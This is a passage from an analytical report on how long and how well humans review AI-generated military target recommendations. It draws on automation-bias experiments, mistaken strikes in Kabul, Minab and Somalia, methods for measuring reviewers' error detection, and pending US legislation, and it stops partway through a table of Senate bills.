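The size of the effect is uncertain, with a statistical range of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second. The researchers picked errors that the workers should have been able to recognise, yet even with 25 seconds the workers accepted a third of them.

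Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied people under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens, following a set of logical rules. The AI's advice was best in about 60 per cent of cases, acceptable but not the best in 20 per cent and wrong in 20 per cent. In half of the conditions, participants saw an on-screen clock and a recommendation to take no more than 60 seconds per alien, though they could go over.

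| When participants saw the advice | Average time, without and with the clock | Share of poor advice followed, without and with the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 76 and 41 seconds | 41% and 59% |
| After giving their own answer | 79 and 55 seconds | 36% and 44% |

People who saw the advice straight away followed much more of the poor advice, but their overall accuracy fell only from 77 to 74 per cent because most of the advice was good. A commander who checked only how often a targeting cell's final decisions were right could easily miss that its staff were following more poor advice.

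The software in both experiments is mostly of historical interest now. Rastogi and colleagues used a simple statistical model, and Swaroop and colleagues set the accuracy of the advice themselves. Current systems can also generate fluent arguments for their recommendations, which affects how people use their time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants took much longer to respond when a language model's explanation was extremely persuasive, but were no more accurate. They followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, and much of the increase was in cases where it was wrong. A long review time may therefore mean that the reviewer was reading the AI's argument for the target rather than looking for evidence against it.

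### Does time pressure always increase automation bias?

It isn't settled that hurried people trust machines more, though some researchers treat it as if it were. *Offloading Score* (2026) lists seven publications as "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools, but one of them, by Swaroop and colleagues, had mixed results. *Offloading Score* then uses the supposed effect to test a new measure of reliance, with 20 people doing a coding task in one hour and 20 in four hours. Because the test assumes the effect, it isn't good independent evidence for it.

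In their earlier experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with time pressure in alternate blocks. When the advice appeared immediately, time pressure did not significantly increase how much poor advice they followed. This may be partly because people who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed. If analysts behave the same way, those who learned to approve targets in seconds during the first weeks of a war might keep doing so when they have more time.

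Time pressure doesn't affect experts' errors in a simple way either. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

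The researchers counted a case as automation bias if a specialist working alone gave an estimate on the right side of a medically important threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in about 7 per cent of estimates both with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each time). But the specialists' errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it.

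With only 19 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a change in how often the bias occurred. The AI improved the specialists' estimates overall, with and without the countdown, so removing the AI would not have made them more accurate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the specialists gave the AI's number more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than they gave their own earlier estimate.

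A targeting review ends in a decision to approve or reject, so how often reviewers are wrong matters more than how far off they are. A reviewer who becomes slightly more inclined to believe a recommendation may still reject it, but when the evidence is closely balanced, that small shift could change a rejection into an approval.

Other studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and others (2008), who found that it increased reliance, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that it reduced it. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less.

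People in a hurry may stick with whatever answer they already have, whether they just worked it out themselves or saw the machine's answer on the screen from the start. This would explain several of these results, though nobody designed the experiments to test it. If so, hurrying does the most harm when the software supplies the target's name, as Lavender reportedly did.

### Are soldiers better at resisting bad advice?

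The most relevant military evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who in May 2025 tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had ten or seven seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an answer from an AI or a human analyst and could change their own.

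In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

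The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This information made little difference to members of the public. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it also means that a commander who exaggerates a system's accuracy could make trained officers less sceptical of it.

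Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, according to the study. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with them from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The analysis has 516 trials, about as many as expected if it includes every easier round with AI advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 such trials.

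The experiment doesn't show what a longer deadline would have achieved, because the harder rounds both cut the time and hid parts of the aircraft, and the results can't separate the two effects. Participants also answered before hearing the advice, which makes it easier to resist. The study does suggest that officers can learn to resist bad advice even when they have only seconds, at least when the evidence is in front of them. Training may not be the whole reason, since the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The two groups still differed in how they responded to advice after the researchers adjusted for this.

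### More time for doubtful recommendations

If time is short, reviewers could spend more of it on recommendations in which the software has low confidence. Rastogi and colleagues tested this approach in a second experiment, giving people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people could also see the AI's confidence, they became better at rejecting wrong, low-confidence predictions.

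The invented curve from the worked example shows when this might help. Suppose the software assigns low confidence to 500 of the 1,000 recommendations, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors, while the other 500 contain 20.

| Average time available | Errors passed if every review is equally long | Errors passed if doubtful cases get more time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 65 | 58 (5 minutes for doubtful cases, 1 for the rest) |
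| 10 minutes | 31 | 29 (15 minutes for doubtful cases, 5 for the rest) |

Moving review time from some files to others helps more when time is short. With an average of ten minutes per file, reviewers already catch nearly as many errors as they can in most files, so moving time changes little.

Giving high-confidence cases shorter reviews works only if the software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping some human review even for high-confidence cases, because a system's confidence may not match its accuracy. In Gaza, the man carrying a militant's phone might well have received a high score, since most of the phone's data would be the militant's. He would then get one of the shortest reviews under a rule based on confidence.

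### Errors that reviewers rarely see

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, so time is not the only thing that affects whether they catch an error. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for objects in cluttered images. People missed the object 7 per cent of the time when it was present in half the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it was present in 1 per cent of them.

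Professionals make the same mistake. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers when the images were mixed into their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent when the same images came in a set with many cancers. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport security officers are also susceptible to the effect, which has been hard to reduce.

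People tend to miss items more often when those items are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. For a target reviewer, the rare item is the wrong recommendation. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, the share of real targets is well below 1 per cent, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent was much higher, but it may still be low enough for the effect to appear. In laboratory searches, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the items they are looking for when those items appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

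Slowing people down may not fix this. The same article describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare items. It used short bursts of searching in which the items were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which in targeting would mean rejecting more correct recommendations.

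People miss rare items for at least two reasons, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. They stop searching too soon, and they want stronger evidence before they accept that they have found one. A longer review could help with the first problem. It does less for a reviewer who sees a phone record that contradicts the recommendation but assumes, after a hundred good recommendations, that there must be a harmless explanation.

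More accurate software can therefore make the human check less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still let fewer errors through. If, again with invented figures, an improvement cut the errors in 1,000 recommendations from 100 to 10 while the share that reviewers caught fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the errors that passed would fall from 40 to 6. But reviewers would catch 4 errors instead of 60, and an army that relied on them to notice a sudden fault in the software would be less safe than it thought.

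In these searches, the tumour or weapon is visible somewhere in the image, whereas in a target review the evidence that a man is a civilian may be spread across several documents or missing altogether. Forcing people to slow down didn't help in quick visual searches, but a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a file can't read it in one.

### Can students, doctors and volunteers stand in for targeting staff?

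None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff on realistic files. Each group of participants resembles them in some ways:

- **Cadets** are future officers with military training, but their average age was about 23 and most had yet to serve in a command. Recognising an aircraft from a picture is also more like confirming a rocket launcher than working out whether a man belongs to an armed group. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sergeants and with officers in the middle of their careers.
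- **Pathology specialists** are experts doing a task from their normal work, so they show that expertise does not remove the problem. But they took part unpaid and without the patient's history, and Rosbach and colleagues suspect that they may have been less careful than usual.
- **Online volunteers** can show how people in general respond to a clock or a wrong suggestion. They had only minutes of practice, though, and everything they needed was on the screen. An intelligence analyst would know far more about the subject but might have to look for the decisive fact in another database.

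Real reviewers might do better than these participants because lives depend on the result, but they might also do worse. The online sessions typically lasted less than 40 minutes and the cadets' survey took about 12, while analysts in a war can work for months. No participant had a superior shouting for more targets, as B. described, or had just seen the enemy kill people they knew.

Experience probably helps. Rosbach and colleagues found that specialists with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates. But an army can't count on having experienced reviewers when it expands its targeting staff quickly.

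Targeting staff may also get less chance to learn from their mistakes. The cadets and the online workers practised on cases with known answers and found out when they were wrong. An analyst who approves a strike on a civilian may never learn of the mistake, particularly if the army counts everyone it killed as a militant.

So the experiments are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Based on them, reviewers given very little time probably miss errors they would catch with more, and a machine's suggestion probably influences people more if they see it before forming an opinion. The experiments can't establish whether a particular kind of file needs two minutes or twenty. An army could find out by giving its own analysts old files with known answers, varying the time allowed, and counting the wrong recommendations they approve and the correct ones they reject.

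## What does a review need besides time?

A reviewer can have plenty of time and still approve an attack on the wrong people. In August 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for eight hours before destroying it in a drone strike that killed ten civilians. Whether more time would have prevented a mistaken attack depends on what the decision-makers lacked, which varies a good deal between cases.

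### Three mistaken attacks

Seven of the people killed in the Kabul strike were children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces were looking for a second attacker. The car's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, had worked for an American food charity for 14 years and was loading containers of water. US forces believed he worked for the local branch of Islamic State and was loading explosives.

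Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul*, published before the official findings, lists many facts that could have corrected the mistake. The charity owned the car, and the "unknown compound" where Ahmadi loaded it was reportedly the charity's office. US officials had also intercepted instructions telling the driver to make several stops. These may have come from his boss, who had asked him to pick up a laptop.

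An Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He recommended giving someone the job of questioning the team's conclusions. The video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch, though he said an observer would have had to be looking for a child to notice.

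The eight hours didn't help much because most of what the analysts saw fitted both explanations. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing it if he is a civilian)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysts began with a 10 per cent suspicion that the driver was a bomber, and that a bomber would certainly load containers into his car. If they thought only one civilian driver in fifty would do the same, seeing him load containers would raise their suspicion to 85 per cent. If they knew that the building was an aid office, where half the drivers load containers, it would raise their suspicion to only 18 per cent. Finding out whose building it was would have helped them much more than another hour of video.

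Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged Ahmadi's car. Nobody has published evidence of this, and people could have made the same mistake without software.

On the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The school had once stood inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The military therefore had years to find the error. Early counts put the dead at 168 or more, while a UN mission later reported 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

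The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the investigation, that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays these findings, but its headline gives AI more of the blame than Bloomberg's list supports. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved.

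Even if Maven recommended the school, that wouldn't show the software was the main problem. If the military's data still placed the building inside a naval base, a careful analyst using the same data might have recommended it too. Just Security also cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, somebody noticed the problem, but the warnings didn't stop the attack.

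The crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had far less time. On 23 March 2003 the battery's computer classified a British Tornado, returning from a mission over Iraq, as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

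More time would probably have saved the airmen, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. The board also identified problems that, if fixed, might have allowed the crew to avoid the mistake within the same minute. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

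### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Individual cases don't show how often reviewers make mistakes. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published one of the few attempts to compare civilian harm before and after an armed force began using AI. Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, who draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared its records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

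| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the first period's rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths came from a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

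American policy also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. The looser rules applied for only about nine months of Airwars' first period but throughout the second, so they could explain much of the increase even if Maven had no effect.

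However, Maven may have contributed to the extra strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and find them faster. If it did that in Somalia, it may also have contributed to civilian deaths, even if each strike was as accurate as before.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the company would need the same data to prove it. The analysis doesn't support the claim that AI made strikes in Somalia safer, nor does it establish that AI made them more dangerous.

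### What else does the reviewer need?

Besides time, a review probably most needs evidence that did not come from the software. Shabibi describes a case from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

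A detection of this kind establishes that a vehicle is there. A reviewer who looks at the same image can confirm this, but not who is inside. To find out more, the reviewer would need a different source, such as a record of where the vehicle came from.

Evidence can also look independent when it isn't. If an informant's report is in both Lavender's data and the man's intelligence file, a reviewer who finds it in the file may think a second source has confirmed the software's conclusion. Each piece of evidence therefore needs a label showing where it originally came from and whether the software has used it.

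**Current data** matters just as much as time, as Minab suggests. An analyst who spends an hour on a ten-year-old map will probably reach the same wrong answer as one who spends a minute on it, and may be more confident in it. A simple remedy is to show the date of every image and report on the reviewer's screen and block approval when the latest image is too old. The age limit depends on the target, because a month-old picture of a bridge may be recent enough while a ten-minute-old report of who is in a house may not be.

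Software can help with this. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that, according to the Pentagon, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed an AI assistant and a layer for Maven that shows information about the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, these tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is different from improving accuracy. Somebody also has to keep the information up to date, and the centre shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

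Reviewers also need to know **when the system tends to be wrong**. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Manson's book reports that the first models sometimes scored below 10 per cent in unfamiliar terrain. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so a reviewer today would need results for the current version in the place where the force is using it.

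A reviewer needs to know in which conditions the system tends to be wrong. One who knows only that it is right 60 per cent of the time would trust it too much in snow, where it is less accurate, and too little elsewhere. Examples of past mistakes may be more useful than percentages, because they give the reviewer something to look for. An analyst who has seen three files in which a militant had handed his phone to a relative is more likely to suspect the same thing in a fourth.

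**Reviewers have formal authority to reject a recommendation** in most descriptions of these systems, but they may have good reasons not to use it. Colleagues may blame an officer for rejecting a man as a target if he later kills someone, but if the officer approves a civilian as a target, quite possibly nobody will ever find out. Officers have even less reason to reject recommendations when the army counts approvals as output.

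To counter this, commanders could judge reviewers by whether their reasons were sound given the evidence they had, and protect a reviewer who had a good reason to reject a target who was in fact a militant. A reviewer's rejection also has to hold through the rest of the process. In Minab, according to the reported account, people raised the right concern and their superiors went ahead anyway. A rule could require commanders to answer a warning in writing before overriding it. This would slow down some attacks, but an attack on a fixed target such as a naval base can wait.

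The reviewer must also be able to **ask for more information** and get it. A "request more information" button is of little use if no analyst is free to answer, or if the target stays on the strike list in the meantime. The reviewer can then only approve or reject the target, and the pressure to produce targets favours approval. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in 2026 would require extra human review when an AI system's output is uncertain or anomalous. That would help only with cases the system flags as doubtful, not with errors it reports with high confidence.

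Such requests need not take much staff time overall. If reviewers sent back 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations and each took two hours to investigate, the work would take 100 hours, the same as adding six minutes to every review. If the reviewers are good at picking out the doubtful files, the investigations will probably catch more errors than the extra six minutes would, because investigators can gather new evidence.

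Finally, a review needs **a record of the reasons**. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI for targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without that information, nobody can work out whether the software made a mistake that a reviewer should have caught.

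A useful record would include what the software recommended, which evidence the reviewer opened, why the reviewer believed it and what doubts remained. Writing two sentences might take thirty seconds, or a little over eight hours for 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers in a hurry may paste in the same two sentences every time, but an auditor could easily spot this sign that the reviews had become a formality.

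### Reducing what the reviewer has to catch

An army can also remove errors before a reviewer sees them, most simply by raising the score at which the software recommends someone. In the earlier example, the software flagged 1 per cent of a region's million civilians and 90 per cent of its ten thousand fighters. Suppose a higher cut-off reduced those shares to 0.1 per cent and 50 per cent, and the reviewers had 1,000 hours in total.

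| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians on the list | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters on the list | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of the list who are civilians | 53% | 17% |
| Review time for each name | 3.2 minutes | 10 minutes |

The higher cut-off removes nine-tenths of the mistakes and triples the time available for each name. If reviewers caught errors at the rates in the earlier invented curve, about 6,400 civilians would remain on the first list after review and about 310 on the second. The second figure may be somewhat too low, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

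The army would also lose 4,000 fighters from its list, which Wolf counts as a military disadvantage it may weigh. In practice, armies are usually under pressure to list more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

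Better features can reduce mistakes without losing as many real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows nine suspicious features has a 90 per cent probability of being a target, but the probability drops to 0.1 per cent if the person is female. Software that accounts for sex can automatically remove nearly all the women from the list. With better data, the Israeli reviewers might not have needed to listen for a male voice, and they could have spent the time checking something the software couldn't.

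The board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found a similar problem with the Patriot's criteria. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have kept the aircraft from ever appearing on the crew's screen as a missile, but they might also have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

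Before relying on any of these settings, the army has to test them on a realistic population. Suppose testers use 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, and the software again flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. Its list will contain 900 fighters and ten civilians, so only about 1 per cent of the names will be wrong. In the region described above, the same software at the same setting produces a list that is more than half civilians. The test would measure the software's flagging rates accurately but badly mislead commanders about how many errors the reviewers had to catch.

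The test also needs to include civilians who resemble targets. Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. A test whose only civilians were farmers and schoolchildren would not show whether the software mistakes aid workers for fighters. A 2026 bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require testing in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. Ideally, such a test would use local data, since families in Gaza and Somalia may have very different travel and phone habits.

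Some aid workers carry emblems that software could learn to recognise. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols protect people and objects marked with the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. According to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm before deployment that a system can handle local aid organisations.

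This seems worth doing, since such a test would be fairly cheap and a failure would be easy to recognise. But it would prevent only some mistakes. Many charities use their own logos, and an enemy could illegally use the red cross to protect weapons. The markings also may not be visible on camera. After Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen workers in April 2024, the Israeli military said its drone operators couldn't see the charity's logo on the vehicles at night. A school like the one in Minab would normally have no such emblem, so the software would need an up-to-date list of schools.

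### How can an army tell whether its reviews work?

Testing the software alone doesn't show how many errors get past the people who use it. Shoker and Dorsey argue that an evaluation has to cover the model together with its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Reviewers who do well in a quiet classroom may do much worse at three in the morning with a hundred files waiting. An army therefore needs to test reviews during normal operations.

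One way to directly estimate the detection rate, the share of false positives that reviewers catch, is to **plant errors**. Staff create files on invented civilians that look like genuine recommendations, add them to the real queue, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 per cent.

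Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the mistakes the testers thought of. If nobody realises that militants are giving their phones to relatives, nobody will plant such a case. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fake files, for instance because they are tidier than real ones. An approved fake with a real address could get a family killed, so the software has to block every planted file before it reaches the staff who plan the attack.

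**Rejection rates** are much easier to collect, because the system already records each decision. They set a limit on how well reviewers can be doing:

highest possible detection rate = share of recommendations rejected ÷ share that are wrong

If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of all recommendations, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A commander who saw both rates would know there was a problem with the review without checking individual files.

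A high rejection rate is less informative than a low one. Reviewers who reject 10 per cent of recommendations might be catching every error, but if they choose at random, they will catch only about 10 per cent of the errors. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting names they hadn't read. The formula also requires a separate estimate of how often the software is wrong at its current cut-off.

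In a **blind second review**, another analyst examines a sample of the same files without knowing what the first one decided. The second analyst should ideally not see the software's score either, since otherwise it may influence both of them in the same way. Simply counting how often they agree is not very helpful, because two people who approve everything will always agree. It is more useful to compare the errors each of them found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

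estimated total errors = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Suppose the first analyst finds 60 real errors and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The estimated total is 100 errors. Together they found 80, so neither found the other 20 or so.

This works only if the two analysts miss errors for unrelated reasons. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the file. The first analyst finds 45 of the other 60 and the second finds 40, with 30 in common. The formula gives a total of 60, so the army would conclude that its analysts missed only five errors when they actually missed 45. To find the rest, the second analyst would have to search for new evidence. That takes much longer, so an army could probably do it only for a small random sample.

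Of these tests, only **checks after strikes** can establish who died. They can reveal kinds of error nobody anticipated, and they cover the whole process from the first recommendation to the explosion. But they come too late to save the people killed, and they cannot identify real targets whom reviewers wrongly rejected.

Official counts of civilian casualties also depend on how hard the military looks. After the Kabul strike, US Central Command at first said it had no indication of civilian casualties, and it was largely newspaper reporters who established who Ahmadi was. In Somalia, US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child near El Buur in 2018 (The Intercept (2020)). Airwars counted at least 79 civilian deaths in two years. Investigators often can't reach the site,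 and local reports may be wrong, but a gap that large makes the official count an unreliable measure of how well reviewers do.

The Pentagon investigated and acknowledged that the strike had killed that woman and child, but it found that staff had followed standard operating procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). That finding may clear the individuals involved, but it is also a reason to examine the procedures, since people who followed them still killed two civilians.

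To get a fair sample, an army would have to investigate randomly chosen strikes as well as those that led to complaints. It would also have to use evidence other than the file that justified the attack. If investigators look up a dead man in the database used to target him and find him listed as a militant, they'll count the strike as a success whether or not the listing was right.

Investigations can also take too long to help during the same campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off an intelligence review connected with Minab. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the main investigation's findings in July. More than three months later, the Pentagon still hadn't published them. Planted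 errors could have given commanders a rough detection rate within the first few days of the war, early enough to change how their staff reviewed the remaining targets.

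## Do current rules say how long a review must take?

As of December 2026, none of the main treaties, national policies or bills sets a minimum review time. The most detailed rules concern autonomous weapons and have little to do with software that recommends targets. When those rules mention time, they usually limit how long a weapon may operate.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

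The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These include many guided missiles. But the directive does not regulate how the operator selects a target. If an analyst accepts a name after twenty seconds and a crew later fires a guided missile at that man, the directive applies to the missile but hardly at all to the analyst's review.

Two of the directive's rules involve time, but neither guarantees a reviewer any. The first requires a weapon to complete its attack within the timeframe its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. The second lets some human-supervised weapons skip the directive's senior-level review if they defend a base or ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond.

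The Pentagon says that humans make the decisions, and Hegseth and Cooper both said so of the campaign against Iran. Congress heard testimony in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure human control. Both can be true. The officer B., for example, could have rejected any name, but he said his approval added nothing.

### What would Senator Kelly's bill change?

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June. Its official title mentions only autonomous weapons, but its main requirements also apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. That phrase seems broad enough to include software that recommends targets. But the bill doesn't define it, and it defines "ultimate human responsibility" with respect to a weapon system, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that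 the bill doesn't cover a database of names.

Ultimate human responsibility, under the bill, means that a commander or operator must be able to understand the context in which the system is working, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The system must also provide enough information about its "decision logic" for operators to understand and oversee it, and must record the data behind each selection and the operators' actions.

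An army could give a system like Lavender a screen that listed the reasons for each score, a button to reject the name, and a log of every click. The system might then satisfy most of the bill's design requirements even if an officer approved each man after twenty seconds without reading any of the reasons. A critic could reasonably reply that information doesn't enable anyone to understand a system if they have no time to read it, but the bill leaves the Pentagon to decide whether to interpret it that way. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design".

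The bill would require independent certification for autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. A system that only recommends targets wouldn't need a certificate.

The bill's record-keeping requirements could be more useful for deciding how long reviews should take. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of incidents, including cases in which an AI capability selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, whether or not anyone attacked it. A false positive that a reviewer caught could therefore count as an incident. The bill models this reporting on aviation safety, where crews report near misses as well as crashes. If the logs also recorded review times, analysts could compare the errors caught in short and long reviews. But errors that nobody notices would go unreported, so the Pentagon would still need something like planted errors to learn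 how many its reviewers missed.

Kelly would also let operators report concerns about a system "without fear of reprisal", and would require regular tests of their ability to identify targets without the system. Both would help a reviewer who doubts a recommendation. However, the protection covers reports about the system's reliability and its interface. An officer who complained that a superior allowed only twenty seconds per name would have to present this as a problem with the interface, or rely on the Pentagon to interpret the provision broadly.

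### The other Senate bills

Just Security compares Kelly's bill with several others from May and June 2026. Some include requirements that could affect how long a review takes, but none specifies a time.

| Sponsors | Requirement | Possible effect on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Schiff | Operators assess whether the system's outputs comply with US and international law | They would need enough time and evidence to make a legal assessment |
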